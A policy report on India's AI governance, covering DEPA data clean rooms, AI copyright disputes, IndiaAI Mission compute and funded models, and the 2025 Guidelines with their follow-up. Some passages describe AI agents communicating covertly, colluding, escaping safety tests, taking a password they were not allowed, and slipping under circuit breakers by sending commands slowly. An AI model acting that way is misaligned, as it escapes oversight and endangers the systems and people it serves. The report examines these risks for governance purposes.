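Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, summarised the idea as "the model travels to the data", according to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). The standard contract may be as useful as the clean room. iSPIRT cites a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in the United States, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate legal agreements and technical connections.

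Differential privacy has a precise definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's record, and let M be the training procedure. For any set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the likely results. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that including a patient's scan can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With an ε of 5, the limit is a factor of 148, which is a much weaker promise. Budgets also add up: two runs with an ε of 1 can together use a budget of 2. A contract that promises differential privacy without stating the budget therefore says little about how well it protects patients.

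Differential privacy usually reduces model performance somewhat, because the noise that hides individual patients also hides some of the medical pattern, especially for rare diseases. DEPA also offers little control over a trained model once it has left the clean room. The contract can stop the start-up from copying scans out of the clean room, but no technical control prevents it from later selling the model to an insurer that wants to reject sick applicants, so the hospitals would have to discover the sale and sue.

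Critics say the handbook gives too little weight to individual consent and to the people whose data is used. iSPIRT replies that requiring consent from everyone can distort the data. In a Canadian stroke registry that asked each patient to opt in, 6.9% of those who consented died in hospital, against 21.7% of those who did not. A model trained only on the first group would have learned little about the worst strokes. This is good evidence against relying on consent alone for medical research, but it does not show that a clean room can lawfully replace consent, which iSPIRT accepts is still necessary where the law requires it. DEPA controls how data is processed, so a hospital would still need a legal ground for processing it unless the data no longer identified anyone.

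DEPA is also far from routine use. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance and healthcare. In the code repository *DEPA for Training*, iSPIRT warns that its reference software is unfinished and unsuitable for production. iSPIRT's technical update, *DEPA-Training*, demonstrates the system on brain scans and credit defaults, and lists fine-tuning of large language models as a planned feature. The system is thus better suited to small, specialised models than to frontier AI, whose developers train mostly on text and code from the web.

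### The copyright dispute

A person who posts publicly online may have no data protection claim over the post, but probably owns the copyright in it. Most recent books, songs and news reports online are also under copyright. Training normally involves copying these works, and copying needs permission unless an exception applies.

India's copyright exceptions are narrow. Section 52 of the Copyright Act lists the permitted purposes, such as criticism, news reporting and private use, including research, whereas American courts can weigh the purpose and market effect of almost any use under a general doctrine of fair use. The drafting committee read the research exception as limited to non-commercial use and closed to organisations. On that reading, neither a company nor a university laboratory could rely on it to train a model.

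ANI, a large Indian news agency, brought the leading case. In November 2024 it sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, alleging that the company had trained ChatGPT on its reports without a licence and that the chatbot had attributed invented stories to it. OpenAI replied that copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it, and that it had already blocked ANI's website from future training. Book publishers and music companies later intervened against OpenAI. The court set out four questions:

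- Does storing ANI's material to train a model infringe copyright?
- Does using that material to generate answers infringe copyright?
- Does section 52 permit either use?
- Can an Indian court hear the case when OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

The fourth question also affects OpenAI's Indian competitors. If Indian copyright law did not cover training abroad, a strict rule would bind start-ups that train in India but leave OpenAI free to use the same articles.

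A committee under the department for industry and internal trade has been working on the same problem since April 2025. The Guidelines asked it to consider an exception for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large collections of works. Its first working paper, in December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence instead. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright owners could not refuse. Developers earning money from their models would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, and a single organisation would distribute the payments. Nasscom, the software industry association, dissented and asked for a mining exception that owners could opt out of.

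Developers argue that a model learns patterns from works and is not meant to republish them, that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of pages, and that a levy would burden Indian start-ups. They point to Japan and Singapore, which permit commercial data mining, and to the European Union, which permits it unless the owner objects. Owners reply that developers make complete copies for commercial gain, and that a chatbot's summary can draw readers away from the newspaper that paid for the reporting. They consider opt-outs inadequate because copies of their work circulate on websites they do not control. Some also dislike the compulsory licence because it would take away their right to refuse and their power to negotiate a price.

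The compulsory licence is a reasonable compromise for the many authors who could never negotiate with OpenAI, and it would give developers legal certainty. Its weakness is that the money would be hard to divide fairly, because most leading developers do not publish what their models were trained on.

The committee's second paper, on who owns what models produce, was due by February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared it.

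### Effects on safety

Data protection law reduces some present harms. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and iSPIRT notes that attackers have extracted real names, phone numbers and private medical discussions from them. A developer that trains on fewer private conversations, or applies differential privacy to them, leaves less for an attacker to find. The Act also requires organisations to ensure that personal data is accurate and complete when they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. That could help a loan applicant whom an automated system rejects because of a wrong record, although the Act gives her no right to an explanation.

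This law could also make better tests possible. The drafting committee wants reliable evaluation datasets that represent India, because a developer cannot tell whether a diagnostic model works for patients in rural Bihar without data from such patients. A clean room could let an outside tester run the model on hospital records without taking the records away. The research exemption might permit this, provided the results did not affect any patient's treatment. These tests would mainly measure accuracy and fairness. Publicly funded datasets, part of the IndiaAI Mission, could also be used for them.

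Neither the DPDP Act nor the proposed copyright licence would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or to leave hazardous material out of the training data. A model can learn to find software flaws from public code and technical manuals, which contain little personal data and often carry licences that allow reuse. A developer could release a model that helps criminals attack a bank even after obtaining every necessary consent and paying every royalty.

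The duty to report breaches has the same gap. The DPDP Act defines a breach as any unauthorised processing that compromises personal data, so if an AI agent broke into a hospital's patient database, the hospital would have to tell the Board and the patients. Theft of a frontier model's parameters could be far more dangerous, because the thieves could run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the developer would have to report the theft under the Act only if it also compromised personal data.

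## What does India's public computing programme provide, and does it carry safety conditions?

The IndiaAI Mission gives Indian start-ups and researchers cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and supports the development of 20 Indian models. The reported terms of that support cover price, intellectual property and, for at least one company, a small government shareholding, but they do not include a safety test.

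### Where the money goes

The Cabinet gave the Mission ₹10,371.92 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to the upper house of Parliament, shows how the money is divided among seven pillars and overheads.

| Pillar | Main purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised GPU time | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
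| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups at every stage | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training laboratories | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for fields such as farming and health | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Access to public-sector data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Research and tools for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

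The Mission allocates ₹20.46 crore to safety over five years, about one rupee in every 500 of its budget and a fifth of what it set aside for overheads. That is less than half a million dollars a year, which can pay for some university projects but hardly for a laboratory that tests frontier models. The small share is not in itself a sign of neglect, because safety research costs much less than training a large model.

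The allocation mostly paid for university projects. By December 2024 the ministry had chosen eight, on subjects such as bias in healthcare systems, privacy, fairness, explanations of model decisions and the auditing of algorithms. They deal mainly with present harms, but two could also help with severe risks: a risk assessment framework for large language models, and work at IIT Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. None of the eight titles mentions cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. The allocation predates the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025.

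Actual spending is harder to establish. The member of Parliament had asked how much of the money the Mission had used, but the answer gave allocations and activities and no expenditure. The Mission's five years end in 2029, and the government does not appear to have approved a successor.

### How a start-up gets GPU time

Private companies own nearly all the GPUs. The government invites them to bid for a place on an approved list by quoting an hourly price for each type of chip. The first call for bids opened in August 2024 and drew 19 bidders. Suppliers now include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. Users apply through an online portal. If the IndiaAI Mission approves a project, it allots GPU time and pays part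 of the bill.

The lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU-hour after three rounds, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay less, an average of ₹65, and ₹92 for an H100, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). A start-up that rents eight H100s for 30 days pays about ₹530,000 for 5,760 GPU-hours, compared with roughly ₹806,000 at the bid price.

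The number of GPUs has grown well beyond the original plan:

- March 2024: the Cabinet sets a target of at least 10,000, as PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* records.
- May 2025: a second round adds 15,916 and brings the total to 34,333, according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*.
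- August 2025: the total reaches 38,231.
- February 2026: the official figure is still "over 38,000", with a target of 100,000. Vaishnaw promises another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India, a government website.
- October 2026: officials describe a new bidding round for 10,000.

A higher figure of 45,000 appears in the headline of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026), but Organiser is a partisan magazine and the figure lacks official confirmation, so "more than 38,000" is safer.

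Even that number counts the GPUs that suppliers have agreed to provide, which may differ from the number running. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs that the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

### Idle chips and long queues

Use has been low. In August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running together would supply that many hours in about ten days. The total may leave out time allotted to developers of foundation models, so actual use could be much higher. Still, a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs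 in India right now" and the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell time to customers abroad at commercial rates.

Two weeks later, the same newspaper, Business Standard, reported a shortage of GPUs. In *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders and investors said that GPUs take three to four months to arrive. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, had money to spend on GPUs but could not get enough of them. Both accounts can be true, because the companies in the queue mostly want to own their chips or secure steady capacity for products already in use, whereas the Mission allots time to approved projects. Some start-ups also have free credits from commercial cloud companies, so they have little reason to apply. Still, the programme has spare GPUs during a shortage, so it is probably not reaching some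 of the people it was meant for.

In the latest round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to applicants as they come forward. This gives suppliers a steady income and moves the risk of idle chips from them to the taxpayer. If the purchase covers continuous use of 10,000 GPUs at the average bid of ₹115 an hour, it will cost about ₹5,000 crore before any payments from users, which is more than the budget for the whole computing pillar. Cheaper chips would lower the cost; the lowest bid for Intel's Gaudi 2 was ₹57 an hour.

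The government is also buying its own machine for a state data centre in Delhi. Its rated speed is about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly what 1,100 H100s can do.

### The argument for spending on data instead

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects to how the budget is divided, not its size. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian help, and that a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years. In Sahdev's view, India's real advantage is its languages, 22 of them listed in the Constitution and hundreds more in daily use, and nobody else will pay to record them.

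Less than 2% of the Mission's money goes to AIKosh, its dataset platform. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* backgrounder of February 2026 lists more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models on the platform. PIB, the government's press office, reported 7,541 datasets for the same month, and 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by the end of 2025. The number of datasets is a poor measure of their quality, and 26,000 downloads is modest for a country with so many programmers.

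Sahdev makes a strong case about data but a weaker one about timing. The long-run fall in computing costs does not help a start-up that needs chips this quarter, and the founder of the robotics company CynLr told Business Standard that prices for industrial-grade chips sometimes double or triple. Good data would also help with safety testing in languages such as Santali and Bhojpuri.

### The models it has backed

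The Mission received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 developers in two phases, including Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. They are to build 12 large models that handle several kinds of input and eight small language models.

Developers keep the intellectual property. For Sarvam, the best known of these developers, the government pays part of the GPU costs in exchange for a stake. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, citing The Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that the subsidy covers up to 40% of GPU costs for selected companies. Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt, that must convert into shares. The government is expected to hold 1–2% of Sarvam, a stake worth $15–30 million at the company's valuation of about $1.5 billion. A stake that small gives the government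 little say over when Sarvam releases a model.

Several developers have released something:

| Developer | Released by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| BharatGen | Multilingual foundation models |
| Gnani.AI | A speech-to-speech model |
| Avataar AI | A video generation model |
| Soket AI | EKA-1, a foundation model |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
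| Chariot | Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model |

Officials told Business Standard that others were still 12 to 15 months from releasing language models (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors*, 2026).

Chariot-1 is the newest, launched on 26 November. Its speech model covers English and ten Indian languages. A language model splits text into tokens, short pieces it processes one at a time, and splitters designed mainly for English break Indian scripts into many small fragments. Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), this needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's splitter on Indian text, and raises performance in Indian languages by 5–8% for the same computing. Three sizes of the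 model, for data centres, laptops and phones, are trained together, which is reported to be 62% faster than training them separately.

Claims about overall quality are vaguer. One official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official named no test, so the figure means very little. A model that answers 80% as many easy questions as its rival may fail nearly all of the hard ones. Construction World reports that some of the funded models beat frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. This is quite plausible, because a model built to read Indian-language forms can beat a much stronger general model at that task and still be far behind it at programming.

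### How much computing a funded model could use

Some foreign laws use training computation as a rough sign of a model's potential danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Unless the provider rebuts the presumption, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

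Suppose the Mission gave one developer 4,096 H100s for 90 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the run achieves 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

This is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. The result depends on the assumptions, and at 30% utilisation the same run would fall slightly short of 10^25.

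The run would take about 8.85 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the government had sanctioned for all 237 projects by August 2026. At ₹92 an hour, the developer would pay about ₹81 crore. The government would pay the difference between that rate and the ₹140 bid, another ₹42 crore, which is twice the Mission's five-year allocation for safety.

A developer may use much less than its allotment allows, since experiments and failed runs take up time too. A second estimate starts from the model itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

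operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 operations only if it trained on about 16 trillion tokens and used every parameter for each one. If it trained on 12 trillion tokens, an assumed figure in the normal range for a recent model of this size, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and if Sarvam's used a tenth, the total would fall to about 7.6 × 10^23. Sarvam's largest funded model is therefore probably below the European threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and far below California's.

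Indian law attaches no duty to either number. A low number also doesn't mean that a model is harmless, because a company that adapts an openly available model starts with the capabilities it gained from someone else's training run, and may use very little computing in its own.

### Too small for the frontier?

Critics who call the programme too small to reach the frontier are right on the arithmetic. The first bidding round included 12,896 H100s. One developer using all of them at the same 40% utilisation would need more than seven months to reach 10^26 operations, a level that the leading laboratories have probably already passed. The full 38,000 chips could reach it in under three months if each matched an H100. But they belong to 14 or 15 suppliers in several cities, and a large training run needs thousands of chips wired closely together.

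In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that India has picked a few companies to back without building the wider industry those companies would need. Giving the same 12 developers more GPUs would not solve this problem.

The government replies that India has a different goal. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that Vaishnaw wants the country to lead in applications of AI, in fields such as farming, healthcare and education, and that officials are finalising a plan for an Indian GPU. The Guidelines encourage smaller, "lightweight" models that use fewer resources. Such a model is the right choice for a farmer who wants spoken advice in Odia on a cheap phone, because a frontier model would be slower and more expensive, and might handle the language worse.

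The reply is less convincing for the uses officials have recently proposed. They told Business Standard in November that the government may ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether, and that defence bodies are reviewing how to use models built under the Mission. A small model that suits crop advice may be poor at finding flaws in military software, and an adversary could be using a much better model.

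### What the government asks for in return

Public computing gives the government an unusual chance to set conditions, because the government decides who gets GPU time, pays part of the bill and, in Sarvam's case, expects to own shares. Even without an AI law, it could use contracts to require developers to evaluate their models and publish the results before release.

There is little sign that the programme carries safety conditions. ANI's account of the August 2026 answer to Parliament covers intellectual property, computing and the models released, but mentions no safety requirement. IANS's report on the Chariot-1 launch, based on a ministry statement, gives efficiency figures but no safety results. A funding agreement could still contain a safety clause that neither report mentions, but unpublished test results would not help a hospital or ministry decide whether to use the model. The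 Guidelines recommend giving testers access to computing and evaluation datasets, which would make tests easier to run but would not require funded developers to run them.

A dispute over Sarvam in November 2026 showed how narrow the existing conditions are. The company had begun selling access to models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI alongside its own. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the angry response. The government replied that its support was for building Indian models and that Sarvam had not misused that support, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam said that the service runs on GPUs bought with private money. On that view, public support applies to a particular model and not to the rest of the company's business. A safety condition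 on Sarvam's own model would therefore not have covered the Chinese models it sells access to, which may be more capable.

The best argument against conditions is that they could drive users away from a programme that already has too few. A start-up with ten engineers cannot run the tests that OpenAI runs, and if the paperwork costs more than the subsidy saves, it will rent from a commercial cloud. But the conditions can vary with the model. A useful test of Chariot's speech model would be whether a fraudster could make it imitate a particular person's voice in Hindi or Tamil. A model that reads land records needs tests of accuracy across scripts and regions. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks makes sense for a large model that writes code, or for any training run near 10^25 operations, and the Mission could supply the GPU-hours for these tests because it has spare capacity.

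The case for testing is stronger if officials go ahead with plans to use the models in defence. Most of the funded models are too small to pose the severe risks that European and Californian law address, but even a weak model's errors can do serious damage in a defence system. A ministry told to avoid foreign models would also have fewer alternatives if the Indian one proved unreliable.

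## What do the 2025 Guidelines ask for, and how much has been carried out?

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* are the country's main policy statement on AI risk. They recommend voluntary safeguards for companies and new institutions for the government. Thirteen months after publication, MeitY has set up the two most important of those institutions, but there is no public sign yet of a national incident database or of a risk framework that covers more than security.

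### From draft to final text

Work on the Guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A sub-committee wrote a draft report, which MeitY released for comment on 6 January 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review them and write the final text.

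MeitY (2025) named the committee's 11 members when it published the Guidelines on 5 November. They included ministry officials, a partner in the law firm Trilegal, a Microsoft researcher and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT. Ravindran, Sharma and Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog had also sat on the sub-committee, so they were reviewing criticism of a draft they had helped to write. Nobody came from the RBI or any other sector regulator, although the committee expects those regulators to do most of the enforcement.

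### Seven principles and one condition

The seven principles that the committee adapted from the RBI, which it calls "sutras", are:

- Trust is the Foundation: people need to be able to trust the technology, the organisations that build it and the institutions that supervise it.
- People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: governance should encourage adoption, and innovators should try to reduce potential harm.
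- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, especially against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: responsibility depends on what an organisation does, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as that is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should have safeguards, detect anomalies, give early warnings and use resources efficiently.

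Under the third principle, "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this favours innovation only when other considerations are equal, although the principle's title suggests that innovation outranks safety. Suppose a health regulator can either allow a triage chatbot now, with monitoring, or hold it back for six months of tests. The regulator should allow it now if the expected harm is about the same either way, but the principle does not settle the question if early release would endanger patients, because other things are then not equal.

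With frontier AI, a regulator often can't tell whether other things are equal, because nobody has measured the danger. The committee does not specify whether a company must then show that its model is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. But it advises regulators to give priority to real and present harm and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". A regulator who wanted to delay a release would therefore probably have to justify the delay.

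### Existing law and six kinds of risk

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It preferred to govern applications of AI, and an annex matches seven common harms with statutes that already cover them. For discrimination by a hiring tool, the annex lists four laws, on disability, transgender people, wages, and caste and tribe, but none of them protects an applicant rejected because of her religion.

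The committee did find some gaps. Indian law bans the use of prenatal scans to reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families would use the information for sex-selective abortion. A model that reads scans could be misused for the same purpose, so the committee asked for a review of that law. This method works well for harms that lawmakers already recognise but less well for severe risks. The annex has no entry for loss of control or for a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

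The committee's list of six risk categories includes severe risks, chiefly under loss of control and threats to national security. The national security category covers disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. The list does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons, one of the main dangers that frontier developers test for. The committee uses "systemic risks" to mean disruption to the supply of AI through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation, whereas European Union law uses the term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

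### Liability and voluntary measures

The committee favours graded liability, which would base an organisation's responsibility on its function, how much risk it could foresee and the care it took. If a bank's chatbot misstates the terms of a loan, the bank might bear most of the blame for failing to check its answers, but the developer might bear more if it had concealed a known fault. The committee proposed no formula and left the detailed rules for later. It also said that safe harbour appears not to cover many systems that generate or modify content. The government has since been unwilling to give Parliament as clear a view.

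Most of the safeguards are voluntary. They include company principles, technical standards, joint industry commitments, and audits that lead to a certification mark. The committee expects low-risk applications to need little more than transparency reports and a way for users to complain. It recommends additional safeguards in fields such as health and finance. It also suggests four incentives: access to regulatory sandboxes, public recognition, technical help, and venture capital for responsible firms.

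Some measures may become mandatory "as the industry matures", with sector regulators enforcing them. The committee does not say how maturity will be judged, so a company cannot predict when a voluntary standard will become a legal duty. The committee already recommends that the government "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, especially those with critical infrastructure. A regulator would have to issue a rule to give these recommendations legal force.

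The committee would use techno-legal tools, such as DEPA and permanent metadata on synthetic images, where there is a clear regulatory objective and many people would benefit. These tools suit rules that software can check, such as whether a hospital has authorised the use of its scans. Before a program could verify that a model is safe, somebody would have to define "safe" and design a test for it.

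### An incident database without penalties

The national database of AI incidents would draw on local ones, which sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep in a common format. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report incidents. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties for doing so. A separate part of the database would hold classified intelligence about AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks.

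Protection from penalties makes sense because a company that expects a fine will hide a fault that others could have learned from. Aviation authorities have long accepted confidential reports of near misses for this reason. But the protection would not cancel other duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CERT-In.

The Guidelines are less clear about what counts as an incident. In the main text, the committee uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which requires that the event lead to harm. The glossary's broader definition covers malfunctions, unintended outcomes and unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an AI agent at a Hyderabad company obtained a password it was not supposed to have, and an engineer stopped it before it did any damage, that would be an incident under the glossary's definition but not under the OECD's. The broader definition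 would be far more useful for severe risks, where near misses may be the only warning.

### Loss of control and AI agents

The committee takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI systems, which it says can change in ways that are hard to predict. It wants a person to be able to review or override a system's actions at critical decision points, before they cause harm. For systems that act too quickly for this, such as those used in high-speed share trading, it suggests built-in limits or circuit breakers that stop the system automatically. In critical sectors, it also recommends regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting procedures.

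In a separate passage on agents, the committee warned in November 2025 that advanced systems might communicate through covert protocols and work together in ways that weaken security or lead to loss of control. It asked for monitoring standards, audit trails and human checks. Less than a year later, on 15 October 2026, CERT-In issued an alert about agents that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and others that criminals were running, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Both kinds had exploited old, well-known security gaps.

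If a state electricity company used an agent to balance supply across a city, it could require an engineer to approve any disconnection of a hospital, halt the agent if it sent more than 50 commands a minute, and log each command. These controls would catch many errors. They would be less effective if the agent sent harmful commands slowly enough to stay under the limit, or if the engineer had to approve so many requests that she stopped reading them. The circuit breakers on India's stock exchanges halt trading when the main index moves by 10%, which is easy to measure. The committee does not suggest what should trip a circuit breaker on an agent, or who should choose the limit.

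The bigger limitation is that these safeguards apply only where an agent is deployed. A human check at the electricity company helps once the agent is working there, but some of the agents in CERT-In's alert had escaped from tests run by AI companies, where no Indian deployer could have added such a check.

The committee does not set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability (at hacking, for example) above which a developer must take extra precautions. It does not recommend requiring developers to test frontier models before release, and it places no special duties on the companies that build them. It recommends stricter safeguards for riskier applications, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. The glossary includes foundation models and agentic AI but not frontier AI.

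The 2025 Guidelines recommend some testing and disclosure, but a developer could decline both and still release its model in India. They call for the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test AI systems, and suggest that companies publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies in a regulatory sandbox would also get some legal immunity if they published what they had tested, which safeguards they had used and what risks they had observed.

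These omissions are defensible. No Indian developer was near the frontier in 2025, so duties on frontier developers would have fallen almost entirely on foreign companies that Indian officials could not easily inspect. Still, the committee could have asked those companies to share the results of tests they already run, which would have taken little extra work. The committee may not have considered such rules closely, since its annex on foreign approaches covers the European Union's requirements for high-risk applications but not its rules for general-purpose models.

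### FREE-AI and regulation by sector

Banking is the best example of how the committee expects sector regulation to work. On 13 August 2025 an RBI committee published its Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). AZB & Partners count 26 recommendations under six headings: infrastructure, policy, capacity, governance, protection and assurance.

Suppose a bank in Jaipur wants to use a foreign developer's model to assess applications for small business loans. Under FREE-AI, the process would look roughly like this:

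1. The bank's board approves an AI policy that covers the system throughout its life, including oversight of the supplier, and reviews the policy every year.
2. The bank's security staff add AI-specific threats to their plans, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.
3. Staff report failures through a tiered system. They might report that the model has begun rejecting nearly everyone from one district, or that nobody can explain its decisions.
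4. The RBI assesses the bank's use of AI as part of its supervision.

The RBI committee also recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off failures. That is sensible for a handful of wrongly rejected loans, since the bank can correct the decisions and learn from them. It would be a poor rule for severe risks, where the first failure might be a catastrophe. MeitY's committee cited the recommendation with some caution and stressed that the rule of law comes first.

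FREE-AI is a guidance report, so it does not bind banks by itself, though the RBI could make parts of it binding. Some RBI rules already apply to AI, including a 2016 cybersecurity framework and 2022 digital lending guidelines that require consent and transparency in automated decisions.

The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), had already amended three sets of regulations in February 2025 to make the firms it supervises responsible for any AI they use, whether they built it or bought it. They are liable to investors for all consequences of relying on its output. This is stricter than graded liability, and much stricter than the tolerance proposed for banks. If the RBI followed its committee's advice, a bank and a SEBI-supervised firm could face very different treatment when the same model failed.

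Sector regulators have much less influence over the model itself. In May 2026 SEBI warned the firms it supervises about AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and named Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. SEBI advised the firms to strengthen monitoring, test their systems and treat the capabilities of AI models as a risk scenario, and set up a task force. The response was useful, but SEBI could not decide who had access to Mythos or what safeguards it had.

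### The action plan a year on

The committee divided its action plan into short-, medium- and long-term steps without giving dates. The short-term steps include the governance group, the expert committee, the risk framework, the circular on applicable law and preparation for the incident database. The database itself and the sandboxes are medium-term steps.

| Step | What the committee asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
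|---|---|---|
| Governance group | A small, permanent body to coordinate AI policy across government | Formed on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Expert committee | Specialists in technology, law, public administration and national security | Formed on the same day, with a narrower membership |
| Risk framework | A classification of AI risks suited to India, including risks to vulnerable groups | Partial: four risk tiers for AI security audits |
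| Incident database | A national system linked to local databases | Proposals and draft standards, but no reported launch |
| Circular on applicable law | A single guide to the laws that apply to AI | Unclear: none in AZB & Partners' tracker of July 2026 |
| Sandboxes | Pilots in high-risk fields | Still a proposal in April 2026 |

The committee proposed a governance group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, with members from the home and foreign ministries and from regulators such as the RBI, SEBI and the Data Protection Board. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) instead makes the IT minister chair of a ten-member group that includes none of those ministries or regulators. The group does include the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. A minister has more power than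 a scientific adviser to get decisions carried out, but leaving out the regulators is harder to justify because coordinating them is one of the group's main tasks.

The word "Economic" in the name reflects a wider remit. Besides the tasks the committee had suggested, the group must assess how AI will affect jobs and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". It is supposed to base that choice on the available data, skills and laws, and on whether workers can adjust. Safety is not a separate criterion, so the group could label a dangerous use "deploy" if the country was otherwise ready for it. The group also has a general duty to study emerging risks and gaps in regulation. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expected the group to push for a law.

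MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives the expert committee six seats: one for the ministry's top civil servant, who chairs it; two for engineering professors, including Ravindran; and three for industry bodies. No seat is reserved for a lawyer or a national security specialist. The chair also sits on the governance group, so the same official helps write the advice and decide what to do with it. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) noted that the committee had not yet announced a first meeting or a work plan.

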